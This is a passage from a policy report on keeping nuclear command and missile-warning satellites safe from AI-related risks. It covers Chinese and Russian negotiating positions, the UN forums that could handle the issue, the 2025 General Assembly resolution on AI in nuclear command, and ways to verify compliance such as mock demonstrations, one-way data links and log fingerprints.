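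There are some signs that China's position is shifting. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association points out that he did not repeat the condition that deep cuts come first. That morning, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States got rid of 2,000 weapons. This may be a loose account of a conversation, and nobody in Beijing has confirmed it. If it is roughly accurate, China has gone from refusing to discuss numbers to proposing one. A cut of that size would equal more than half of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the US military stockpile.

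However, China's main argument does not apply to AI and satellites. A promise not to jam warning satellites, or not to treat silence as approval, restricts a state with 600 warheads no more than a state with 3,700. China has treated these subjects differently. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan, but four months later Xi agreed to the Lima statement. Officials should therefore keep proposals on command systems separate from any proposal to count Chinese warheads, even though colleagues who work on warheads will want to use one as leverage for the other.

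China may also gain more from a rule protecting warning satellites than it would have a few years ago. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, SIPRI found in 2026 that China had begun to keep some silo-based missiles at higher readiness and had made progress towards launching on warning.

Russia's conditions are broader. After the NPT conference, Ryabkov said that the conditions for a "substantive, equitable, and mutually acceptable" dialogue were fundamentally lacking. The war in Ukraine is a large part of the reason. In January 2024 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov rejected an American offer of arms control talks, saying Washington could not expect them while it supported Ukraine against Russia. Washington had made the same link when it stopped the earlier dialogue because of the invasion. Better relations between Trump and Putin have removed some political obstacles but have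 not yet produced a meeting. Russia is also unlikely to discuss a rule on jamming without bringing up the commercial satellites that Ukraine's army uses.

China and Russia share one condition, which concerns missile defence. Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability* that the two countries issued a joint statement in May 2026, days after Xi had received Trump in Beijing. They warned that the American Golden Dome system would have "serious negative consequences for international security". Neither government has said publicly that it would refuse to discuss warning satellites unless Washington gave up the interceptors.

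Washington has three ways to respond. It could offer to limit interceptors, which would give it the most to trade but would meet strong resistance in Congress. It could refuse to discuss them, and probably get no agreement on satellites. Or it could acknowledge the link without accepting a limit, as in New START, whose preamble stated that offensive and defensive weapons affect each other but whose terms left missile defence almost unrestricted. Moscow accepted that formula in 2010, when the United States had a few dozen long-range interceptors on the ground. It may want more now that Washington plans to put interceptors in orbit. The third option is still the best opening, because it concedes little and would at least show whether Russia and China want a concession or only an acknowledgement.

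An American negotiator could also use one of Ryabkov's arguments. The day after Shenzhen, he said that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone, given the new kinds of weapons that have appeared, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He probably had American conventional missiles and missile defences in mind, but anti-satellite weapons and software that searches for mobile missiles are also new kinds of weapons. If Russia wants a wide agenda, it can hardly object when the United States adds them.

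### Matching each rule to a forum

No single forum is likely to produce the whole set of rules, so it makes sense to divide them.

| Forum | What to seek there | First step | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review process | National statements on human control that others can compare | Ask the five to answer the same short list of questions | Objections that risk is displacing disarmament |
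| P5 process | Shared definitions | Ask the French chair to add AI and satellites to the agenda by name | The quarrel over nuclear testing |
| US–Russian talks | The duty to report interference, and procedures for a failed satellite | Reconvene the 2021 working group on strategic effects | Ukraine |
| US–China AI dialogue | Methods for testing software | Define an "AI incident" and name the offices on duty | Trade officials who lack the expertise or authority |
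| US–China military memorandum | Notice of interference with warning systems | Add one sentence before signature | Another dispute over Taiwan |
| Three-way dialogue | Keep-out distances for satellites | Agree on a date and on who will attend | Missile defence, or no meeting at all |

Small agreements between pairs of states can add up to one rule, as they once did for a modest promise. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. China and Russia made a similar promise that September, as did China and the United States in June 1998. At the NPT conference in May 2000, all five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that none of their nuclear weapons was targeted at any state.

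That took more than six years, and it was an easy case because nobody could verify the promise and a crew could aim a missile again within minutes. The clauses under which only a person may order nuclear use and silence never counts as approval are easy in the same way, so they could probably follow the same path, starting with the Lima statement. A ban on jamming satellites is harder because it would restrict conventional war. China, Russia and the United States would have to accept the same limits at about the same time, since none of them will want to give up jamming the others' satellites while its own can still be jammed.

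## Using United Nations forums on space and military AI

A ban on jamming warning satellites would have to include China, Russia and the United States, but a nuclear war that began with jamming would harm every country. The other 190 members of the United Nations can use several UN forums to say what they think those three should do. None of these forums has a clear mandate for nuclear command as a whole, because the UN divides its disarmament work by type of weapon and by where the weapon operates.

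### Which forum handles what

The General Assembly's First Committee, which includes all 193 member states, deals with disarmament and international security. It meets every autumn and approves draft resolutions by majority vote. The full Assembly then votes on them, usually in December. The committee can take up any security subject, including AI in nuclear command, but its resolutions are not binding.

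The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is meant to negotiate disarmament treaties, and its 65 members include all nine nuclear-armed states. Its agenda has long included preventing nuclear war and preventing an arms race in outer space, so AI in command systems and attacks on satellites would both fit. But the members need consensus even to adopt an annual programme of work, and they have not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban in 1996.

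The Assembly also set up a separate working group on space in late 2024, open to all states. It works by consensus and is due to finish in 2028. Its members can discuss a rule protecting warning satellites, but its subject does not include software in a warning centre on the ground.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of the year, but in November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not promise that it would be binding, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer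 robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Because the convention covers conventional weapons, it does not apply to nuclear command.

A newer UN process covers military AI more generally. It began in December 2024, when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The process concentrates on uses other than autonomous weapons, to avoid duplicating the Geneva talks. In principle, its remit includes nuclear command. So far it has produced reports and informal discussions.

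The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in the Netherlands in 2023, are separate from the UN. Each ends with a non-binding text that governments can endorse. At Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a text that repeated the American, British and French promise of human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China did not endorse it, and Russia has not taken part in the summits. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and neither China nor the United States did.

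| Forum | How it decides | State in December 2026 | Is nuclear command in its remit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly and First Committee | Majority vote, not binding | Active every autumn | Yes |
| Conference on Disarmament | Consensus of 65 members | No treaty since 1996 | Yes, if members agree to work on it |
| Working group on space | Consensus, open to all states | Runs until 2028 | Satellites only |
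| Autonomous weapons talks | Consensus of 128 parties | Extended to 2028 | No |
| UN process on military AI | Discussion, with majority votes in the Assembly | Early and informal | Yes, in principle |
| REAIM summits | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Support fell in 2026 | Yes, in the 2024 text |

SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) says that governments could adapt existing initiatives on military AI to nuclear weapons, but not easily. A commander of conventional forces can show a foreign delegation how an officer approves a drone strike, but few governments would describe the equivalent step in a missile-warning centre, even to an ally.

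### The resolution on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. Mexico proposed it and sponsored the original draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Bolivia and Brazil were among the countries that joined as sponsors later.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming human control and oversight and ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also tell other states how they carry out these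 policies, voluntarily and as far as national security allows. The third paragraph calls for shared understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The resolution covers more than Biden and Xi's statement at Lima, because it calls for control over command systems as well as over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software that filters warning data is part of a command system, so it would fall under the first paragraph. But the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", so a government could claim that an officer who glances at a screen provides both.

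India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say that the second paragraph's request to publish a policy isn't addressed to them, because "nuclear-weapon States" in UN documents usually means the five that the NPT recognises. The sponsors may not have intended this gap.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as the nine against. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* summarises the reasons that some of them gave:

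| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None listed |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI risks beyond command systems, and ignored differences in how states run and disclose those systems |
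| India | Abstained | None listed |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, so their votes against the resolution can't mean that they reject the principle.

The Western complaint is accurate, because the only benefits of AI that the Assembly mentioned concern disarmament, such as checking that states have dismantled their weapons. But the resolution does not forbid software that reduces false alarms, as long as people oversee it. France, Britain and the United States could have abstained and explained what they thought was missing, as Pakistan did. The three states were more likely worried about the word "demands" and the prospect of having to report every year on secret systems.

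Russia's reason would be more convincing if the five nuclear-weapon states had AI on their agenda. They do not, so waiting for them to go first means an indefinite delay.

The United States also opposed the Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Softer wording on nuclear command might win over France and Britain without changing the American vote, because Washington objects to the UN dealing with military AI at all.

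Mexico has kept working on the subject. On 3 November 2026 its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said that Mexico was promoting an initiative to keep AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). It is not yet clear whether the initiative has led to a successor to the 2025 resolution. "Weapons of mass destruction" also covers chemical and biological weapons, but a rule about decisions to use such weapons would be narrower than a rule about command systems.

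### Banning space weapons or setting rules of behaviour

States have argued for years about whether to ban weapons in space or set rules for behavior there. China and Russia want a ban. They submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The revised draft defines a weapon as a space object built or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects in space, on the ground or in the air.

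Besides its objections about ground-launched weapons and verification, the United States pointed out that a party could legally build space weapons and store them on the ground, then leave the treaty and launch them all within weeks. China and Russia have left verification to a possible later protocol.

The 2008 draft defined force to include temporarily disrupting a satellite's normal functioning, which would cover jamming. In 2014 China and Russia narrowed the definition to actions intended to inflict damage. Brief jamming does not damage a satellite, so the later draft probably permits it. An official who wants to protect warning satellites could ask the two governments to restore the 2008 definition, which would be a good test of how much protection they want for satellites.

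In 2020, Britain started the main effort to set rules of behaviour with a General Assembly resolution that invited states to say which actions in space they considered responsible or threatening. Supporters of this approach argue that space weapons are too hard to define, but anyone with a good telescope can see one satellite approach another. Rules of behaviour can also cover weapons on the ground.

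China and Russia reply that such rules would leave every weapon legal and let the strongest space powers decide what counts as responsible. Voluntary rules might also fail as soon as a war began. These objections have some force, but a ban that could not be verified would not be much more dependable.

Each side has also proposed limits that suit its own forces. The Sino-Russian draft would stop American interceptors in orbit but would not restrict Chinese and Russian ground-launched missiles. Western states proposed ending destructive missile tests after the United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite.

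The dispute over whether to seek rules of behaviour or a binding treaty matters less for warning satellites than for most other subjects, because a ban on interfering with them could be both. It would forbid an act rather than a device, and China and Russia, which prefer a treaty, already include a promise not to use force against satellites in their draft. The harder problem is that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries may all want to keep the option of jamming.

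The two camps have blocked or outvoted each other in several votes. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on states to promise not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Of the four states that had destroyed a satellite with such a missile, only the United States voted in favour. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

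The first working group on behaviour in space ended in 2023 without an agreed report, after Russia objected to the draft. The Assembly then approved two new groups, one on behaviour, proposed by Britain, and one on a treaty, proposed by Russia. Delegates would have spent years having the same argument in both groups. In late 2024 the Assembly replaced both with the present working group, whose mandate includes voluntary and binding rules.

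The argument also reached the Security Council, which can pass resolutions that bind all states, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. In April 2024, after American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, Japan and the United States proposed a resolution calling on states not to develop such weapons. The draft went further than the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not building one for that purpose. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

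Russia and China had first tried to amend the text to call for keeping all weapons out of space. The amendment received seven votes, two short of the nine it needed. A similar Russian draft also received seven votes and failed in May. Russia argued that it made no sense to single out nuclear weapons while leaving others free to deploy every other kind of weapon.

Russia's veto shows how little agreement the Council can reach on satellites. Russia refused to strengthen even the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit unless the text also covered conventional weapons. The veto does not prove that Russia is building the weapon it was accused of developing, because Russia had opposed partial rules for space long before the accusation.

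### How a subject gets lost between forums

Suppose somebody jams a warning satellite, the software that interprets its data was never trained on jammed signals, and the crew receives a false alarm. A government that wants to prevent this has to raise each part of the problem in a different forum. It can raise the jamming in the working group on space, which does not cover the software, and the software in the UN process on military AI, which was not designed to discuss satellites. How long a president should have to decide is a nuclear weapons issue, for the Conference on Disarmament or NPT meetings.

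Even jamming is split between the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, and disarmament forums. The union already forbids harmful interference, and in 2024 several European governments complained to it about interference with their satellites that they traced to Russia. But under its constitution, states keep their "entire freedom" over military radio installations and only have to prevent interference as far as possible. The union's engineers can identify a source and ask a government to stop, but they have no authority over military operations, so a complaint about deliberate jamming soon goes to a disarmament forum.

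An underwater drone that carried a nuclear warhead and chose its own route and target would raise the same difficulty. Delegates at the autonomous weapons talks could object that their convention covers conventional weapons, while the military AI process leaves autonomous weapons largely to those talks. The drone could therefore fall outside both forums.

In practice, officials also leave subjects to other forums. According to an automated summary in Citizen Portal's *UN official warns of erosion of arms control* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters in April 2026 that governments were discussing AI in nuclear command in Geneva and elsewhere, and that the NPT conference might not address it directly. Five months earlier, Russia had argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss AI in nuclear command before the General Assembly did.

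Commercial AI creates another division between UN committees, because armed forces increasingly buy models that companies also sell to the public. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft covers only non-military uses. If a defence ministry adapts a commercial model to summarise intelligence, the subject moves to another committee even though the model is mostly the same.

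Resolution 80/23 could have fixed this, but the Assembly asked existing forums to act "within the respective mandates", which lets each forum say that the subject belongs elsewhere. The sponsors probably needed that phrase to reassure states that feared a new bureaucracy. A later resolution could keep the phrase and still name one forum to collect the others' work and report back each autumn. The First Committee is the obvious choice because its mandate clearly covers the subject.

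### What a majority can do when nuclear-armed states object

A majority in the General Assembly can approve a treaty text that one state has blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India prevented the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the nuclear test ban treaty. Australia took the text to the Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, and opened it for signature within weeks. The treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion this century.

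This precedent is less encouraging for AI in nuclear command than it looks, because China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all supported the test ban in 1996. The Assembly had to overcome only one objector, rather than most of the states the treaty was meant to restrain.

The 2022 vote on anti-satellite tests is closer to the present case, because two of the states with the weapon opposed it. No state is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did so in November 2021. It is tempting to give the Assembly some of the credit, but such events were always rare. There were four between the start of 2007 and the end of 2021, or one every 3.75 years. If that rate had not changed, the chance of five years without one would be

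$$e^{-5/3.75} \approx 26\%$$

The quiet period may reflect a norm taking hold, but it could also have occurred without one. More than ten years passed between the American interception in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019, even though no such resolution was in place.

RSIS argues that opposition from the nuclear-weapon states shows that a non-binding resolution can create expectations they want to avoid. This is probably partly right, since a government that thought the text meaningless could have abstained. But voting against it also had few consequences for them. A better sign of influence would be a nuclear-armed state publishing a more detailed policy because others kept asking for one.

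Majorities in the UN General Assembly have had limited success with autonomous weapons. The Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution on them in 2024 by 161 votes to 3, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia later voted against it in the full Assembly, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) explains that the resolution added informal talks in New York, where no single state could block discussion. More recently, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But when seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed treaty negotiations in Geneva this November, they got two more years of talks instead because decisions there require consensus.

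Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the Geneva talks and write one themselves, as other governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That might work for weapons that dozens of countries could buy. It would do little for nuclear command, because only nine states have nuclear command systems and a treaty they did not join would not restrict them.

The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by calling on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states stayed away, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The parties can keep the subject in the news and press their nuclear-armed allies, but they have no nuclear command systems of their own to change.

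### Broad participation or a small group

The main argument for involving all states, as for raising AI at NPT conferences, is that states with no say in the warning software would also suffer from its mistakes. The Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned at a forum before the ban treaty's conference that fast AI could leave less time to deliberate and to calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

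States without nuclear weapons also have some practical influence. Some host radars and satellite ground stations that the nuclear powers rely on, or have companies that supply parts and software. A host government could ask how its ally uses AI to process the data before it renews an agreement for a base. These states can also start agreements that nuclear powers later join. *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) looks to the 1967 agreement, drafted in Mexico City, in which Latin American states agreed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. By 1979 all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified a protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against the Latin American states.

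But that promise did not require anyone to discuss a warning system, which experts will do only in private. The members of a small group can also trade concessions that participants in a large meeting would criticize in detail. But they can also do nothing, and the P5 process has existed for years without producing a text on either subject.

The two kinds of forum have worked well in sequence. In 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States each said that they did not intend to place nuclear weapons in orbit. That October the General Assembly welcomed their statements and unanimously called on all states to refrain from doing so. Diplomats then turned the promise into Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967. The Assembly had extended the two powers' promise to other states and made it more awkward to abandon, without forcing either power to accept anything.

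An official could take the same route on human control in about two years. China and the United States already have the Lima statement, and could add that silence never counts as approval. The Assembly could then welcome that statement and ask all states that possess nuclear weapons to match it, which would also close the gap left by the term "nuclear-weapon States". If the sponsors added a sentence on software that reduces false alarms, they would address the reason France and Britain gave for voting against the 2025 text.

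The working group on space has until 2028 to finish its work, and any member can block its report. Officials taking part should ask for the report to include one sentence recognising that interference with missile-warning satellites could cause a nuclear war by mistake. The Soviet Union and the United States acknowledged that danger in their 1971 agreement, so Russia would find it awkward to object. The sentence would also give China its first opportunity to acknowledge the danger.

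## Checking whether states keep the rules

A government can easily agree to a sentence in a UN report, because nobody will visit its warning centre to check whether it is acting accordingly. The draft clauses on human control and on satellites would restrict what armed forces buy and do, so a government that accepted them would want evidence that its rivals were complying. Inspectors have decades of practice at getting such evidence about missiles, but almost none with software. What they could learn about satellites depends on which act a rule forbids.

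### Why missiles are easier to check than software

Missiles are large, take a long time to build and need silos, trucks or submarines, which satellites can photograph. When photographs aren't enough, inspectors can take measurements. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a detector to tell the two apart by their neutron emissions. Any trained person could repeat the measurement and get the same result.

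Inspectors can't check software by taking physical measurements. Lin points out that satellites can't see it, that an inspector standing beside a computer can't tell what it is doing without viewing the code it is running, and that a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with uranium, whose enrichment inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure to distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material. Permitted and prohibited computations don't leave different physical traces in a data centre. A technician can also copy a program within minutes, show inspectors one version and run another.

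Even with a complete copy of a machine-learning model, an inspector could have trouble establishing what it does. An engineer can search a conventional program for the instruction that sends an order, but a machine-learning model stores what it has learned as a huge set of numbers. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for interpreting those numbers do not yet give results that experts would generally accept as conclusive. The inspector would have to feed the model examples and watch what it did.

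### When monitoring is itself a threat

Better inspection tools would help, but they could also make the inspected state less willing to allow their use. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to make secret cheating unattractive, but not so much that the other side could exploit the information in a war or an arms race. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states will not agree, even though both would be better off with a deal.

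The first condition can be written as an inequality. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, a state will comply if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given month, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward for compliance that the other side could offer and then withdraw, *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying.

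Suppose *S* is 10 and *G* is 40. For a weapon that needs a factory, λ might be 5% and *k* 1, so monitoring would have to catch only about 5% of attempts each month. For software that a small team could write at almost no cost, with λ at 20%, monitoring would have to catch 75% each month. Even the 75% figure is optimistic, because Coe and Vaynman assume that the other side sees the new weapon as soon as the work succeeds, and nobody outside would see new software.

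But if cheating brings no gain, *G* is zero and the state will comply without monitoring. A state would probably gain almost nothing by breaking a promise not to let a machine order a nuclear launch. The gain would be very large if it broke a promise not to use AI to find a rival's mobile missiles.

Inspections in Iraq failed because they did not meet the second condition, security. After the 1991 Gulf War the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, but it was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The office that hid the weapons programmes also managed his personal security, so inspectors who learned enough about the programmes would also learn how he was protected. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the inspections. American officials took this as a sign that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded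 in 2003.

**Command software** has a severe form of the same problem. To check whether a warning model can keep an alarm from reaching its crew, an inspector would want to know which signals it discards. An enemy could use that knowledge to disguise a real launch or fake one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* summarises a proposal for states to agree to share model weights, code, training data and logs for inspection, with privacy protections. A warning centre would need those protections to be nearly perfect, because the files the inspector needs contain the secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that inspections expose more when a technology is more widely integrated.

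A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A government whose warning satellites have gaps, or whose new software often fails, would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

**Satellites** look more like the battleships of the 1920s, which the great powers limited without inspections because a shipyard could not hide a hull that took years to build. Radars and telescopes can likewise follow a satellite without its owner's permission, so a state could monitor a rule about distances with little risk to anyone's security. The trade-off between checking and security returns if the rule depends on what a satellite is for. Somebody would have to examine it before launch or fly close to it in orbit, and a close inspection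 would look just like the approach that a keep-out zone forbids.

A ban on jamming fits the theory less well. Coe and Vaynman wrote about building weapons, which takes time and gives monitors a chance to notice. Armed forces already own jammers and could legally keep them under a rule that bans only their use. Monitoring could show that someone had broken the rule, but would seldom give warning beforehand.

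The theory also assumes that both governments want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* doubts that this is true today, and argues that willingness has to come before enforcement. Even willing governments must decide how much uncertainty about compliance to accept, and technical experts can't decide that for them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Neither figure came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

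### Why states wait

In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, Justin Canfil (2019) explains why governments seldom limit a technology before they have it. Canfil argues that the leading state keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it, but because its rivals are secretive too, the leader cannot judge how far behind they are. By the time it learns that they are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is in a competition it cannot win. Early limits appeal only to a leader with unusual foresight that suspects its advantage will be short-lived. Canfil tests the argument on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems and a set of anticipatory agreements going back to 1850.

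Perry World House lists the wish to keep options open during early adoption as an obstacle to agreements on AI, citing Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*. This wish is easy to recognise in Washington. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) observes that China strongly prefers international arms control on AI, and regards Chinese military aims as fundamentally at odds with American ones. An official who thinks the United States is ahead will suspect that a limit mainly helps China.

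This reasoning is persuasive for software used to find submarines or mobile missiles. It is much weaker for warning software, because the leading country gains nothing from a rival's mistakes. If a Chinese model falsely detects an American attack, the United States is in danger. It therefore has a reason to discuss how to prevent false alarms, even while it refuses to discuss anything that would slow its own progress.

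### Five ways to check AI in a command system

No available method would prove that a secret command system complies with a rule on AI. Several would make cheating harder, but some would burden the inspected state much more than others.

| Method | Evidence it yields | What it gives away | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of prohibited functions | A text that others can quote | Very little | Rename the function, or perform it in a system the declaration leaves out |
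| Exchange of testing and certification procedures | What the state counts as a failure and who can reject a system | Weak points, if it includes the test cases | Send a good manual and follow a worse one |
| Demonstration on a mock system | How one version behaves in chosen scenarios | Screens and crew procedures | Run different software in the real centre |
| Physical separation of AI from launch circuits | No visible connection on the day of the visit | The layout of a sensitive site | Hide a connection or add one later |
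| Logs examined after an incident | What the software reported and what the crew did | Sensor performance and reaction times | Record selectively, or withhold the logs |

A declaration that lists systems can miss AI used in systems that aren't on the list. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that leaders' view of a nuclear crisis also depends on conventional sensors, intelligence systems and ordinary computer networks. A government could truthfully declare that no AI interprets its nuclear warning data, even if a language model wrote the intelligence summary given to the president with the warning. The declaration should therefore describe what reaches the decision-maker instead of naming systems.

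States could base an exchange of procedures on Lin's checklist, which treats an application of AI as less risky if mistakes matter little, people have time to review its output, someone can compare that output with a known correct answer, and the rest of the system keeps working without it. Officials could tell each other which of these conditions each kind of use must meet, without sharing any code. But these exchanges would soon reach a limit. Jeffrey Ding studied past American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information (summarised in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

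Mock systems have a precedent in work on dismantling warheads. In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection with a mock weapon and worked on a detector with an "information barrier", which would give inspectors a yes or a no and hide the measurements. The INF negotiators had earlier solved a similar problem. Washington demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It instead proposed access to one missile factory and a sensor there that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

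Visitors could use a mock warning centre to answer equally narrow questions. They could raise an alarm, leave the crew's console untouched and see whether the system treated the lack of a response as approval. They would learn much less about rare errors. If they chose 300 scenarios and saw no failures, they could be 95% confident only that the software failed in fewer than 1% of scenarios of that kind.

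Checking that warning computers are separate from launch systems is the closest equivalent to a missile inspection, because inspectors can look for a physical cable between them. Engineers can also install a one-way data link, which lets a warning computer receive sensor data but gives it no electronic path to the launch system. Inspectors could examine a sample link and perhaps put a seal on it. Like the separation that Kimball proposes, a one-way link would not stop a president who believed a false warning from ordering a launch.

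Logs would be most useful for explaining a false alarm that frightened the other side. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape would supply all the data a real attack would. A log could show where the data came from.

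The host could calculate a digital fingerprint of each day's log and send it to the other side, so that later tampering could be detected. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would be different if anyone altered the log, and it does not reveal the log's contents. After an incident, the host could release the log and the other side could check it against the fingerprint. This would not help if the host had recorded false data from the start.

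Much of the research on verifying AI concerns systems other than those used in nuclear command. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, including security features in chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and power sensors. Baker and colleagues designed these for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, while a nuclear warning model might run on a few computers in a bunker. The layers that rely on people (interviews, whistleblowers and spies) could apply to both. Baker and colleagues think these layers need little preparation but are unsure how well they would work. In a warning centre, few people would know whether the state was keeping the rules, and they would face prison or worse for telling a foreigner.

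Governments could start with declarations, procedures and a mock demonstration, since none of these exposes a working system. They should then put the most effort into separation, because it lasts longest.

### One system and one update

Suppose Chinese visitors test an American warning model on a mock system in 300 scenarios and see no failures. Technicians from both countries take a digital fingerprint of the model, and the United States promises to report any change to it. The visitors now have good evidence about the copy they tested, but only an American promise that the real warning centre is running it. To check that, both sides would need to trust a device at the centre that reads the fingerprint.

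In March a company launches a new type of space rocket. The model rates it as a probable missile, and the crew correctly rejects the alarm. Engineers retrain the model on data from the launch and install the new version. Its fingerprint is different, so the Americans notify China as promised.

The assurance from January ends at that moment. Retraining can change a model's answers to scenarios that have nothing to do with the new rocket, and the fingerprint shows only that something changed. The Americans could have kept the old version until the visitors returned, but no sensible government would leave a known fault in a nuclear warning system to satisfy an agreement meant to prevent false alarms.

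A matching fingerprint shows that an AI model has not changed, but the centre using the model may still behave quite differently. For example, without touching the model, a technician could lower the rating an alarm needs to go forward from 95% to 90%, and a commander could rewrite the procedure so that the crew must pass these alarms on.

If engineers update the model every two months and visitors come twice a year at random times, each tested version will stay in use for another month on average. For about two months of the year, the version in use will be one the visitors have tested. They could improve on this by including the settings and procedures in the fingerprint, and by asking the host to rerun an agreed set of tests after each update and send the results. The one-way link would need no new test, because retraining the model does not change the wiring. That is a good reason to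 write rules about connections and crew authority, which change rarely, rather than the model's contents.

### What can outsiders learn about an attack on a satellite?

| Event | What outsiders can usually establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Close approach | The satellite's path and owner | Its purpose |
| Destructive missile test | The launch site, the time and the debris | Very little |
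| Missile test that hits nothing | The launch and the trajectory | Whether it was a weapon |
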